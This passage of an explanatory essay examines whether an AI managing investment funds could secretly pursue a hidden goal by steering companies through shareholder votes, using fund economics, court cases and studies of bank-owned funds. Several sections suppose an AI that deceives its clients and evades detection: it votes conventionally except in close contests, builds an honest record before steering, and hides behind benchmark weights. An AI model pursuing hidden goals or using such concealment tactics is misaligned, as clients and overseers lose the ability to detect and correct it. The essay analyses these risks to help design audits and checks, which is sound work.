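In one of Dasgupta and Mathews's numerical examples, potential clients make up 40 per cent of investors and start with 20 per cent of the company. If the clients can dictate the contract, the fund ends up with about 54 per cent of the company and its managers own about 37 per cent of the fund, which gives the managers an effective stake of 20 per cent in the company. The managers then put half as much effort into monitoring as would a single investor who owned 40 per cent of the company directly and could bear as much risk as all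 the clients together. If the managers dictate the contract, the fund still holds about 34 per cent of the company, but the managers' stake is practically zero and they do no monitoring.

The first outcome resembles an activist hedge fund, which buys into companies to change them, and the second resembles a mutual fund. The evidence Dasgupta and Mathews cite roughly fits this. Estimates of hedge fund managers' own share of their funds' assets range from 7 to 20 per cent, while about 57 per cent of mutual fund managers have no money in the funds they run. The size of a fund's stake in a company is therefore a poor guide to how closely the fund watches it.

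An AI owns no part of the fund it runs, so φ is zero. The AI therefore loses nothing directly when the company is harmed, and would care only if its goals included returns or if poor returns would lose it capital. This again extends the model beyond its original purpose. In the model, a manager with no stake does nothing because effort is costly and brings no reward, but a hidden goal could make the effort worthwhile for an AI.

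The model does not help estimate how much an AI would steer. It has no benchmark and leaves out investors' flows, which Dasgupta and Mathews think could either strengthen monitoring or weaken it by making managers care more about short-term results. It also has only one fund, and Bolton (2026) notes in *Discussion of Delegated Blocks* that the problem becomes more complicated with several managers. The separation itself does carry over, and it is widespread. Griffin (2026), in *Mass Corporate Governance*, cites an estimate that institutional investors control the votes of about 71 per cent of publicly traded shares, largely on behalf of other people.

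### Absolute losses, other shareholders and published votes

Clients still lose money when active return is zero, and in principle they could notice the fall in the fund's total return. This check works best for hedge funds that promise to beat cash. The return on cash does not fall when a power company's share price does, so the whole loss counts against the manager.

For an index fund, the loss in the example is 0.10 points in a year when the market might rise or fall by 15 per cent. Total returns would reveal steering only if it seriously damaged a large part of the market. If an AI reduced every company's value by 1 per cent a year, the index would be about 18 per cent lower after 20 years than it would otherwise have been. Investors might notice that the country's shares had lagged those of other countries, but they would have many other explanations to consider before suspecting the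 AI.

Leaving would not be worthwhile even for a client who knew the cause. Morley and Curtis's argument for exit assumes that a client can escape a fund's future costs by moving to a better one. A client who moves to another fund tracking the same index still owns the harmed company and bears the same loss. Leaving would take a few votes away from the AI, but other investors would get almost all the benefit.

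Other shareholders are a stronger check, because a loss that is tiny for a fund is large for a company. If the $50 billion company loses 10 per cent of its value, a manager with 5 per cent of the shares passes $250 million of the loss on to its clients, and the other shareholders bear the remaining $4.75 billion. Some of them follow the company closely. Kahan and Rock, in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance*, defend voting by index funds but accept that hedge funds and large active managers are often better placed to deal with poor performance at a particular company. The company's board may also refuse the AI's request, and journalists may ask why a sensible firm began a ruinous project.

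This covers steering that visibly damages one company. It works less well if the damage is small or takes years to appear. Even when shareholders see a bad decision, they may blame the chief executive and leave the AI free to try again elsewhere.

They also need votes to reverse the decision. Lund describes how the activist fund ValueAct won a seat on Microsoft's board with less than 1 per cent of the shares, because Microsoft knew that large institutions supported it. An AI that controlled those institutions' votes could refuse such support. In Lund's extreme case, passive funds own 51 per cent of a company and can outvote every informed shareholder, though no single AI is close to that position. Smaller investors are unlikely to change the result because, as Christian Hutzler explains on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they have little reason to study a ballot.

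Colleagues at the same firm can sometimes stop a bad vote. BlackRock's index team at first opposed the $18 billion merger of two professional-services firms, Towers Watson and Willis, but BlackRock's active managers persuaded it to vote in favour, and the merger went through. Lund warns that such help is not guaranteed, because active funds hold far fewer companies than index funds do. An AI that cast the votes of both kinds of fund would remove this check.

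Published voting records can expose steering through shareholder votes, including votes that cost the fund nothing. American mutual funds have to disclose how they voted, so a client can check whether an AI followed its written voting policy. A single odd vote proves little. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours free markets, points out that the big index managers routinely vote in opposite ways on contested climate proposals. The standard of acting in investors' best interests is so vague that all of them can claim to meet it.

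A pattern across hundreds of votes would be better evidence. An auditor would have reason to investigate if the AI in the pension scheme's fund opposed directors at power companies far more often than its policy implied, and if most of those directors had resisted giving data centres priority. The AI could make the pattern harder to detect by voting conventionally except when the result was close.

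Vote records also leave out private meetings, where a large shareholder can ask for a change without a vote. Bebchuk and Hirst recommend making these meetings more transparent. Without a record of them, only the company or the firm that runs the AI could tell clients what the AI had asked for.

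## The case that high returns are the greater danger

When a fund beats its benchmark, its clients have little reason to ask what its AI said in private meetings, and they are more likely to invest more money. Pessimists consider this the most dangerous case, because good returns lead clients to trust the AI even though returns reveal little about its goal, and the new money buys more shares for the AI to vote.

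### What a good year reveals about an AI's goal

Suppose a different AI runs each of 1,000 funds, and 10 of the AIs have a hidden goal. A client who picks a fund at random has a 1 per cent chance of picking one run by such an AI. An honest AI beats its benchmark in 70 per cent of years. An AI with a hidden goal is equally skilled but gives up some return to gain influence, so it beats its benchmark in 60 per cent of years.

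After one year, 693 of the 990 honest AIs have beaten their benchmarks, and so have 6 of the 10 that steer. The chance that a successful fund has a hidden goal is therefore

6 / (6 + 693) = 0.86 per cent

The good year has lowered the client's estimate from 1 per cent to 0.86 per cent. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence. How much the client learns depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, and here the rates are so close that the client learns almost nothing. A bad year would raise the estimate to 1.33 per cent, which is not much more informative.

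These pass rates are realistic for a good fund. Pictet's AI fund would beat its index in about seven years out of ten if it hit its published targets, and in about six if steering reduced its annual return by half a percentage point.

The same good year is far stronger evidence of skill. Suppose the client initially thought the AI was equally likely to have skill, with a 70 per cent pass rate, or no skill, with a 50 per cent pass rate. One success raises the probability of skill from 50 to 58 per cent. This is a sensible reason to invest more, but not to stop checking how the AI votes.

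An audit that tests for hidden goals directly could do much better. If it cleared 90 per cent of honest AIs and only 10 per cent of those with hidden goals, a pass would cut the estimated probability that an AI has hidden goals from 1 per cent to about 0.11 per cent.

The example assumes that honest AIs and those with hidden goals are equally skilled. Without that assumption, a good year can raise or lower the estimated probability that an AI has hidden goals. If AIs with hidden goals were more capable than honest ones and beat their benchmarks in 80 per cent of years, a good year would raise the estimate to 1.14 per cent. If they were less capable and did so in only 30 per cent of years, it would fall to 0.43 per cent. Selecting funds by return therefore removes incompetent AIs with hidden goals and keeps the competent ones.

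Extraordinary returns do sometimes attract scrutiny. Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that trades by computer model, had such good results that the US securities regulator examined it after Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light in 2008. Its founder, Jim Simons, later said that the officials "didn't find anything" (Oster and Burton, 2024, *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds*). After Madoff, the obvious question was whether the profits were real, and a steering AI with real profits would pass that kind of examination too.

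### How skill could pay for steering

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, try to explain why investors put money into funds that have done well, even though those funds mostly fail to keep beating the market. In their model, managers differ in skill, but all find it harder to beat the market with more money, because large orders move prices against the fund and research gets spread too thin. Nobody, including the manager, knows how skilled a manager is, so everyone learns from the fund's results.

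After a good year, investors raise their estimate of the manager's skill and add money. They stop when the costs of managing a larger fund cancel out the return they expected above the benchmark. Past success therefore doesn't predict future success, even though the manager is skilled.

A simplified version, with a steering cost added, is

fund size = (alpha before scale costs − fee − steering cost) / scale cost per dollar

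Alpha before scale costs is the return above the benchmark that the AI could earn on a very small fund. Suppose this alpha is 4 per cent a year, the fee is 1 per cent, and each $1 billion in the fund lowers its return by 0.1 percentage points.

| Steering cost per year (%) | Fund size ($ billion) | Return lost to scale (points) | Average active return after fees (%) | Fees per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
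| 0 | 30 | 3 | 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | – | – | 0 |

An honest AI attracts $30 billion, and one that spends 1 per cent a year on steering still attracts $20 billion. Steering shrinks the fund, as expected in the optimistic case, but the AI's skill keeps it from losing all its capital until the steering cost reaches 3 per cent.

The shortfall caused by steering should drive clients away, but it disappears once enough of them have left, because a smaller fund loses less to scale and that saving offsets the cost of steering. The remaining clients then earn an average active return of zero, as they would if the AI did not steer, so they would see nothing wrong. From then on, the firm that runs the AI bears the loss, collecting $200 million a year in fees instead of $300 million. The firm has a motive to find out why, but its $20 billion fund looks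 just like one run by an honest AI with an alpha of 3 per cent.

If clients direct their money to the best results, a more skilled AI with a hidden goal can also attract more of it than an honest one. The steering AI, with an alpha of 4 per cent, attracts $20 billion, while an honest AI with an alpha of 2 per cent attracts $10 billion.

### Where the original model differs

Berk and Green's model, in which managers hide nothing from investors, does not include the steering cost. With the cost added, investors can estimate only alpha minus that cost, so they cannot tell a brilliant AI that steers from a good one that does not.

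The formula also treats alpha as known, but investors in Berk and Green's model learn about it gradually and react most strongly to the returns of young funds. With the values Berk and Green fit to American mutual funds, a fund that beats its benchmark by 10 percentage points in its third year grows by about 53 per cent. In its eleventh year, the same result brings growth of about 32 per cent, because investors have a longer record to judge by. An AI that could wait would therefore do best to build an honest record first and begin steering once investors react less to a poor year.

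Berk and Green include fixed running costs, so a fund closes before it shrinks to zero. If the fund in the example cost $20 million a year to run, it would close once it fell below $2 billion, which would happen at a steering cost of 2.8 per cent.

The most important omission is that a successful manager in the original model can put part of the money in the benchmark instead of picking shares with it. With the same figures, an honest manager would actively invest $20 billion and index another $20 billion. If steering took 1 point from the return on the active part only, the fund would actively invest $15 billion and index $7.5 billion. The indexed shares carry votes like any others. They also reduce tracking error, so a fund comes to resemble its benchmark as it succeeds, and the benchmark comparison reveals less of any harm the AI does to the companies the fund owns.

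Farnsworth (2025) argues in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* that Berk and Green mishandle investment returns that push a fund away from its best size. In Farnsworth's alternative, investors judge managers against their peers as well as a benchmark. This comparison would help expose a steering AI if its peers were honest, but not if they were copies of the same model with the same hidden goal.

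The prediction that skill attracts capital has some support. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2015) measures skill by the dollars a fund extracts from markets, about $3.2 million a year for the average fund. It finds that differences in skill last for as long as ten years and that investors put more money into better funds.

### Capacity as a limit on a successful AI

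The main reply to the pessimists is that no strategy can absorb unlimited money. If $1 billion grows 50 per cent a year from returns and new money, it reaches the $30 billion ceiling in a little over eight years. Another eight years at that pace would take it to almost $770 billion, but the scale cost in the example would then be 77 points a year. Growth has to slow long before that, so an AI's early growth is a poor guide to how much it will eventually control.

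A ceiling of $30 billion still allows a good deal of steering. If the mandate permitted such large stakes, $30 billion would buy 5 per cent of each of twenty companies worth $30 billion apiece. Limited capacity keeps a stock-picking AI from dominating the whole market, but it may not protect a particular industry.

The height of the ceiling depends on the scale cost, which is hard to measure. Better managers tend to attract more money, so a simple comparison of large and small funds understates how much size lowers returns. Following each fund over time avoids this problem but overstates the effect, because a fund grows after a lucky year and its returns then fall back to normal. In *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015) corrected for both problems in a sample of 3,126 American share funds. They estimate that an extra $100 million in a fund lowers its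 return by about 2.5 basis points a year, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

If that effect were real and stayed the same at every size, each additional $1 billion would lower returns by 0.25 percentage points. The ceiling in the example would then be $12 billion for an honest AI and $8 billion for one with a steering cost of 1 per cent.

Pástor and colleagues found a clearer effect from the size of the whole active fund industry. When active funds' share of the stock market rises by 1 percentage point, the average fund's return falls by almost 0.4 points a year, because more money is invested in the same opportunities. That share grew from 2.4 per cent in 1979 to 16.8 per cent in 2011. The average fund's estimated skill also rose over those years, from 24 to 42 basis points a month, but funds did no better against their benchmarks because their competitors had improved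 too.

This finding is disputed. Adams, Hayunga and Mansi (2022), in *Scale and Performance in Active Management are Not Negatively Related*, attribute it to errors in 168 of 332,516 observations and find no such effect after 2001. Pástor, Stambaugh and colleagues (2021), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Active Management*, answered an earlier version of the criticism. Half of the 168 observations came from one fund, the Growth Fund of America, which Pástor and colleagues see no reason to exclude. Their result hardly changed when they removed doubtful data amounting to about 3 per cent of the sample, and it held when they dropped the quarter of observations with the most extreme returns. They are defending their own work, but these checks make data errors an unlikely explanation.

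The same fund held more than $270 billion in mid-2021, nine times the limit in the example, so no single ceiling should be taken literally. Pástor and colleagues also report that size lowers a fund's return most clearly when they measure size on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling lowers the return by the same amount. Growing from $30 billion to $60 billion would then lower the return no more than growing from $1 billion to $2 billion, and a skilled AI could manage much more money than the simple formula suggests.

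Funds also differ greatly in how much size reduces their returns. Barras, Gagliardini and Scaillet, in *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry*, estimate the alpha on the first dollar and the effect of size on returns separately for each American share fund between 1975 and 2019. The average alpha on the first dollar is 3.0 per cent a year, so the 4 per cent in the example is good but not exceptional. A typical increase in size (one standard deviation) lowers a fund's return by an average of 1.3 percentage points a year.

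Barras and colleagues find that funds with the highest alphas usually also have the highest scale costs, because "great investment ideas are difficult to scale up". The funds that extract the most money from markets are only slightly better than average at finding ideas, but their ideas keep working with more capital. An AI with very high returns may therefore be less dangerous than one with modest returns on a strategy that can absorb a lot of money.

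They also find that 62.9 per cent of funds return less than their benchmarks after fees, which should not happen if investors withdraw money until a fund breaks even. One explanation they suggest is that investors overestimate skill. If so, a steering AI could keep more capital than the formula allows, although its clients could then notice the shortfall in returns.

All these estimates come from human-run funds and probably overstate how much size would reduce an AI's returns. A human team with more money has to find more good investments, and its limited attention makes that harder. An AI could run more copies of itself to study more companies. But a large order moves the price no matter who places it, so size would still reduce an AI's returns to some extent. This price effect matters most for funds that trade often or buy small companies, where Pástor and colleagues found that growth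 in the industry reduced returns the most.

### What Renaissance did with its best fund

Renaissance's Medallion fund is the best-known example of a highly profitable strategy that works only with a limited amount of money. According to Oster and Burton, it earned almost 40 per cent a year from 1988 to 2023, after fees that eventually rose to 5 per cent of assets and 44 per cent of profits. Simons believed its algorithms would stop working if the fund became too large. The firm refused new money from 1993, removed outside investors in 2005 and paid out the profits every year to keep the fund at around $10 billion.

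If Medallion had kept its profits, $1 billion growing at 40 per cent a year would have passed $30 billion in just over ten years, even with no new clients. Renaissance evidently judged that the fund could not grow that much and keep earning the same returns.

Medallion would also have been a poor tool for steering companies. Teitelbaum (2007) reports in *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* that the fund turned over its holdings dozens of times a year. It would therefore seldom have held shares long enough to influence management. An AI that made its money the same way would have to give up much of its advantage to become a long-term shareholder.

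But a small star fund can help its owner sell a larger one. In August 2005 Renaissance opened a fund for outsiders, Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF), which held American shares for months or longer. Simons said it could in theory manage $100 billion. Teitelbaum reports that it had $25.6 billion by September 2007, when Medallion had about $6 billion. So an AI might gain shareholder votes fastest by earning a reputation in a small fund and using it to attract investors to a large one.

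RIEF, the larger fund, did not share Medallion's success. In 2009 Medallion gained 41 per cent while RIEF lost money for the third year in a row, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund rises 41% in 2009, RIEF falls* (2010). In 2020 Medallion gained 76 per cent while Renaissance's funds for outsiders had double-digit losses. An investor quoted in Institutional Investor's *Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020* said that Medallion and RIEF had only their software and senior managers in common. BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* reports that, years after RIEF opened, Renaissance's three funds for outsiders together held about $26 billion. That is roughly a quarter of what Simons had thought RIEF alone could manage.

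Renaissance's history therefore supports both sides. Its best strategy stayed small, but its reputation attracted far more money than that strategy could use, up to a limit. A fund can also escape its clients' control by no longer needing them, as Medallion did. Once it managed only its employees' money, outsiders had no capital to withdraw and no returns of their own to compare with a benchmark. An AI that traded only its owner's money would likewise be accountable only to its owner.

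### Index funds that carry votes

Pessimists can answer that a fund's size limits its returns from picking stocks, but that an AI needs only votes to steer companies. An index fund has no stock-picking advantage for new money to erode. Chicago Booth's *In Active Mutual Funds, Bigger Still Isn’t Better* points out that a large active fund must have impressed investors at some time, which need not be true of an index fund. An index fund can grow just by charging low fees, and it holds shares in every company in the benchmark year after year.

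A firm with a skilled AI could use its profits to make an index fund cheaper. In the example, the steering AI's active fund brings in $200 million a year in fees. If the firm gave up all of that, it could cut the fee on $1 trillion of index money by 0.02 percentage points. Clients would pay slightly less than elsewhere, and the AI could vote shares worth fifty times the active fund's holdings. If the index fund kept the benchmark's weights, any damage the AI did to the companies would not appear in the fund's active return.

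But this answer weakens the pessimists' own argument. Cheap index funds compete on price, so skill at picking shares helps them only by earning money to subsidise them, and any rich firm could pay for that subsidy without a skilled AI. Running an index fund also doesn't give an AI control over the fund's votes unless the firm hands them over. A long record of high returns might persuade the firm to do so, but it would be little evidence that the AI could be trusted with them.

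### When an advantage in returns would matter most

High returns add to the danger only if steering costs the AI a significant part of its returns, but less than its alpha minus its fee (3 per cent a year in the example). This could happen if the AI needs unusually large stakes in a few companies and has to accept lower returns to hold them. If it can steer by voting shares at benchmark weights, it gives up almost no return, and an AI with no investment skill could do the same. If steering costs more than alpha minus the fee, investors withdraw their capital.

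The AI would also need an advantage that lasts when rivals adopt similar systems. Suppose AI attracts so much new money that active funds' share of the stock market grows by 5 percentage points. Pástor and colleagues' estimate implies that this would take about 2 points off every fund's return. An AI with an alpha of 4 per cent would be left with 2 per cent. Its fund would shrink from $30 billion to $10 billion if it were honest, and from $20 billion to nothing if it had a steering cost of 1 per cent. Strong competition therefore restores the optimistic case, at least for steering that reduces returns.

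The advantage would also have to work with a lot of money, and in shares that the fund keeps long enough to vote. If an AI's scale cost were a tenth of the one in the example, it could attract $200 billion while giving up 1 per cent a year. A small fund's high return on rapid trades, like Medallion's, would be much less worrying than a steady 2 or 3 per cent on shares in large companies held for years.

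No AI-run fund has yet shown an advantage of that kind. The AI-only ETFs are too young to have proved lasting skill. Together they manage only a thousandth of the $30 billion ceiling, so their results do not show how much money they could manage before losing any advantage.

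## What it costs a fund to influence companies

How much return an AI gives up depends on how it tries to influence a company. It can vote the shares its fund already holds and talk to management as a shareholder. It can also buy extra shares, refuse to hold any, or finance a private company on terms that other investors would reject. Human investors have used all four methods, though not always openly.

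### Voting the shares a fund already holds

At ExxonMobil's annual meeting in May 2021, a small investment firm called Engine No. 1 won three of the oil company's twelve board seats while holding 0.02 per cent of the shares, Argus Media reports. Engine No. 1 had campaigned for five months, arguing that ExxonMobil's weak response to climate change put shareholders' money at risk.

Engine No. 1's own votes hardly mattered. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each backed at least two of its four candidates, according to Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021). Bloomberg's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist* reports that BlackRock, which voted for three, owned 6.6 per cent of Exxon. That is about 330 times Engine No. 1's stake. Vanguard had 349 million shares and voted for two, according to *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (2021). A federal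 court later found that none of the three winners would have been elected without BlackRock's votes.

BlackRock and Vanguard were already among the largest shareholders, so they didn't need to buy shares for the contest and spent little on it directly beyond staff time. Their clients would have lost money only if the new directors made ExxonMobil less valuable. Even then, a fund that held ExxonMobil at its benchmark weight would have lost no more on the stock than the benchmark did.

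An AI could not have secretly done what Engine No. 1 did, because the firm had to campaign publicly and put forward candidates. It could much more easily have imitated BlackRock. Fortune (2021) reports that several large pension funds and the biggest proxy advisers (firms that recommend how to vote) had publicly backed the campaign. BlackRock also gave a commercial reason for its votes, saying that the board lacked energy experience and had no adequate strategy for a low-carbon economy. An AI with a hidden goal could have cast the same votes and given the same reason.

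Engine No. 1 won at ExxonMobil because many institutions agreed with it, so the result does not mean that 6.6 per cent of the votes is usually enough. According to Skadden, private investors usually support management and reportedly held about 40 per cent of the company. An AI could decide a contest that was already close but could seldom make one close by itself.

### The American Airlines case

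BlackRock's votes led to the closest thing yet to a trial over steering. In 2023 Bryan Spence, a pilot at American Airlines, sued the airline and the committee that ran its retirement plans. He alleged that they had let BlackRock use the plans' shares to pursue environmental and social aims at the expense of employees' savings. The plans had about 117,000 members, and BlackRock managed roughly $11 billion of the plans' money, including all their index funds. BlackRock was not a defendant. It had announced its aims in open letters, so the case was more about contested goals than hidden ones.

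American pension law requires those in charge of a plan to be prudent and loyal. In its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* of January 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas held that the airline and its committee had been prudent but disloyal.

Courts judge prudence by what other plans do. Spence could not name any plan that monitored its managers more rigorously, or any that had dismissed BlackRock over the ExxonMobil vote to protect its members' finances. Undisputed evidence showed that BlackRock's funds had charged lower fees than the alternatives and earned at least comparable returns.

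The committee checked those returns at least quarterly, with help from a consultant, Aon, whose research team had more than 600 people. Yet it did not seriously discuss how managers voted until September 2023, after Spence had sued. BlackRock was supposed to confirm every quarter that it had followed its voting guidelines, but it repeatedly failed to. An airline official testified that the confirmations had arrived, then admitted that they had not. The court reasoned that the confirmations would have revealed little anyway, because the guidelines included environmental and social considerations.

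Whether a fiduciary has acted loyally depends on its motive. BlackRock owned about 5 per cent of American's shares and $400 million of its debt, and the official who supervised BlackRock for the plans also managed the airline's own relationship with it. The judge concluded from emails and testimony that the airline's interests had influenced how it supervised BlackRock. He also dismissed BlackRock's financial explanations for its votes as a pretext. Others dispute that finding. A commentator quoted by ESG Dive said BlackRock had supported only the proposals it thought would add value, and that other investors had voted the same way.

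The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas awarded Spence no money in its *Final Judgment* (September 2025). Precedent required him to show that the disloyalty had caused an actual economic loss, and the judge found that he had not. The judgment gives no estimate of what the votes cost. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that Spence needed to compare the plans' performance with what it would have been without the breach. The firm thought it would be "far-fetched" to conclude from the trial record that the votes had made the plans underperform.

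The amounts help explain why. Suppose the whole $11 billion had been in funds with 1 per cent of their assets in ExxonMobil, and the vote had reduced the company's value by 1 per cent. The plans would have lost $1.1 million, or 0.01 per cent of the money, which is about $9 per member. Ordinary price movements would hide a loss of that size.

Experts on both sides used event studies, which compare a share's price movement around an event with the movement expected from the rest of the market. The court states that ExxonMobil's shares fell after the vote but that other energy shares fell too, so the drop alone does not isolate the effect of the new directors. Spence's own expert had co-written an article warning that event studies have low power, meaning they often miss small but real effects. Spence's failure to prove a loss therefore leaves open whether the votes lost the plans money, made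 them money or had no effect.

The judge still issued a permanent injunction, reasoning that savers may need protection even when nobody can measure their losses. American may not let anyone vote its plans' shares for non-financial goals that conflict with members' best financial interest. It must also appoint two independent members to the committee for five years and certify each year that its managers vote solely to maximise long-term returns. How well such rules would restrain an AI depends on whether anyone can establish why it voted as it did.

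Texas and other states threatened to withdraw their employees' retirement money from BlackRock without waiting for proof of a loss. BlackRock then supported fewer environmental and social causes, according to the court. In 2024 it left Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that puts pressure on large polluters. A threat to withdraw can therefore restrain a manager even when its votes have not lowered its returns, but these clients knew BlackRock's aims because it had published them.

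### Buying extra shares

An AI that needs more votes can hold more of a company than the benchmark does. If the extra shares are fairly priced, the fund takes more risk but on average loses only the trading costs. The fund loses more if the AI buys shares that it expects to do badly, pushes up their price by buying, or keeps them when an honest manager would sell.

Banks that run mutual funds provide the best evidence of how large this cost can be. In *Asset Management Within Commercial Banking Groups*, Ferreira, Matos and Pires (2018) examined 7,220 actively managed funds in 28 countries that invested in their home country's shares between 2000 and 2010. A bank's knowledge of its borrowers might help its funds perform well, but the funds might also perform badly if they buy borrowers' shares to help the bank win their business. The bank-owned funds' alpha was 92 basis points a year lower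 than that of unaffiliated funds. The gap was almost as large before fees, so higher fees explain little of it.

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether lending was the reason by identifying companies to which a fund's parent bank had arranged a large loan in the previous three years. The average bank-owned fund had 14.7 per cent of its assets in these borrowers, compared with 8.8 per cent for index funds with the same benchmark. One German fund, run by a subsidiary of Deutsche Bank, had 56.9 per cent of its assets in Deutsche Bank's borrowers, 17.1 percentage points more than comparable index funds.

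The bank-owned funds that favoured borrowers most trailed unaffiliated funds by 32 basis points a quarter, while the other bank-owned funds trailed by 20. Because even funds that showed little favouritism trailed, the full 92 basis points cannot be the cost of influence. Comparing the funds' trades in borrowers with their other trades gives a smaller estimate of about 26 basis points a year for the average fund, though the difference between the two sets of trades is not statistically significant. For the funds that favoured borrowers most, the estimate is about 77 basis points a year, and the difference is significant.

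To test whether banks just hire worse managers, Ferreira and colleagues compared each of 132 funds that parent banks had sold to independent owners with a similar fund that was already independent. After the sale, the sold funds reduced their holdings of the old parent's borrowers by 2.4 percentage points more than the comparison funds did, and their quarterly alpha improved by 41 basis points more. The results were similar for funds that kept the same manager, so a change of manager doesn't explain them.

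This is good evidence that bank ownership harmed performance, but holding fewer borrowers can't explain the whole improvement. Moving 2.4 per cent of a fund into other shares would add 41 basis points in a quarter only if those shares beat the old ones by 17 percentage points. The funds must have improved in other ways too, perhaps by choosing better among the borrowers they still held.

Index funds owned by banks did not lag other index funds. Their managers had little freedom to favour the banks' borrowers when choosing stocks, which supports the view that favouritism caused the losses in actively managed bank-owned funds. But bank-owned index funds could still vote in borrowers' interests without lagging other index funds.

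The banks' funds seem to have sided with management at companies that borrowed from the banks. In 17 countries outside the United States, shareholders opposed executive pay plans less often at companies where the lenders' funds held more shares. A one-standard-deviation increase in those holdings was associated with about 0.54 percentage points less opposition, around a tenth of the average. Holdings by funds whose parent banks had not recently lent to the company showed no such link. The banks also seem to have gained business. The chance that a bank would lead a company's next loan was 15.8 per cent if its funds held the company's shares and 12.6 per cent if they did not.

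Part of the cost probably came from supporting borrowers' share prices. The banks' funds tended to buy a borrower's shares when other funds were selling them heavily, and they lagged most in falling markets. An AI whose goal was only to gain votes could buy at quieter times and hold the shares, so it might pay less than the banks' clients did.

Outside the United States, these clients were slow to leave. When an unaffiliated fund fell ten percentile places within the worst-performing fifth of funds, its yearly flows dropped by about 4.0 per cent of its assets. For a bank-owned fund the drop was 1.3 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. American investors in bank-owned funds did respond to poor results. The underperformance was concentrated in bank-owned funds sold only to private investors, while those that also had institutional clients did not lag significantly.

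Ferreira and colleagues conclude that this inertia lets bank-owned funds keep a large market share despite earning less. But the protection seems to have been incomplete. By their figures, bank-owned funds' share of the market for domestic equity funds outside the United States fell by a third between 2000 and 2010, from 60 to 40 per cent. In the United States it fell from 18 to 11 per cent, only slightly more in proportion. Banks that sold their fund businesses may account for some of the decline in both places.

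Bank-owned funds distorted their portfolios to serve an aim their clients had not chosen, much as an AI with hidden goals would. But the banks gained from the distortion, and outside the United States the fund managers who most favoured their bank's borrowers were less likely to lose their jobs. A firm whose AI pursued its own goals would usually lose fees and gain nothing, so it would have more reason than a bank to replace the AI.

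### Refusing to hold a company

An AI could also try to punish a company by selling its shares. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) argues that this achieves very little. The company loses no money when one investor sells its shares to another, and the buyer probably cares less about the seller's cause. Selling can therefore hurt the company only by lowering its share price enough to raise its cost of capital, the return investors require for financing it.

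Berk and van Binsbergen calculate the change in the cost of capital from the fraction of capital that avoids the targeted companies, the fraction of the market those companies make up, and how closely their shares move with the rest. In the United States, socially conscious investors own less than 2 per cent of the stock market and avoid about a quarter of companies. The avoided shares move closely with the others, so other investors need only a tiny reward to hold more of them. The cost of capital changes by 0.44 basis points, or $44,000 a year on a project that costs $1 billion.

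A simplified version of the calculation shows why the effect is so small:

extra return on avoided shares = 2p(1 − ρ) × d × γ/(1 − γ)

Here p is the yearly return above cash that investors expect from shares, ρ is the correlation between the two groups' returns, d is the avoided companies' share of the market, and γ is the share of capital that avoids them. The formula assumes that the two groups are equally risky and that the remaining investors care only about risk and return. Those investors have to raise their holding of the avoided companies from d to d/(1 − γ) of their money, which hardly changes their risk if the two groups' returns are highly correlated.

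If p is 6 per cent, ρ is 0.93, d is 25 per cent and γ is 2 per cent, the extra return is 0.43 basis points. It rises to 2.3 basis points if 10 per cent of capital avoids the companies, and to 84 if 80 per cent does. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise find that socially responsible investors would need more than 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. They also found little change in companies' share prices or cost of capital when they joined or left the index tracked by the world's largest social index fund.

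The fund that refuses to hold these companies loses almost nothing on average, but its returns differ visibly from the benchmark's. With the same figures and a yearly volatility of 16 per cent for each group, leaving out a quarter of the market lowers the expected return by only about a tenth of a basis point but gives a tracking error of about 1.5 per cent.

The shortfall may be larger in practice. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) cites research by Hong and Kacperczyk, which found that shares many investors avoided earned strong returns. If such shares beat the market by 2 percentage points a year, a fund that left out 5 per cent of its benchmark would trail it by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

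A fund that sells its shares also loses its votes, so an AI that wants to change a company has good reason to stay invested. An index fund cannot sell while the company remains in the index. In a 2018 letter that the Texas court quotes, Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, gave this as a reason why voting and talking to companies mattered more than ever.

### Financing private companies on soft terms

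Money has a much more direct effect when it goes to the company itself. Suppose a private power company wants $100 million to build a plant that will serve only data centres, but ordinary investors won't fund it because they think the plant would be worth $90 million. If the AI provides the full $100 million, the plant gets built and the AI's clients are $10 million poorer. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend this method to investors with social aims because the project would not happen without their money. Refusing to finance a profitable project has much less effect, since other investors will usually fund it.

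Barber and colleagues studied how much return investors give up when they knowingly back funds with aims besides profit. Their sample was 4,659 venture capital and growth funds, which buy stakes in young private companies. Of these, 159 were impact funds, which openly pursued a social or environmental aim as well as profit. The impact funds' internal rate of return was 4.7 percentage points a year lower than the other funds', after allowing for differences in industry, starting year, location and whether the fund was the firm's first, second or later one. The internal rate of return is the steady yearly rate that would turn investors' payments into the money they got back.

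The gap is very large by the standards of listed shares. Over ten years, $100 million grows to $259 million at 10 per cent a year but only $168 million at 5.3 per cent.

A poor result does not prove that investors had expected one, and not every fund reports its returns. Barber and colleagues therefore also looked at about 24,000 decisions to invest. They estimated the return investors could have expected from each fund given what they knew at the time, then measured how much a higher expected return and a social aim each raised the chance of an investment. If a social aim raises that chance as much as 3 extra percentage points of expected return would, investors are willing to give up 3 points for that aim. Barber and colleagues estimated by this method that investors were willing to give up between 2.5 and 3.7 points a year.

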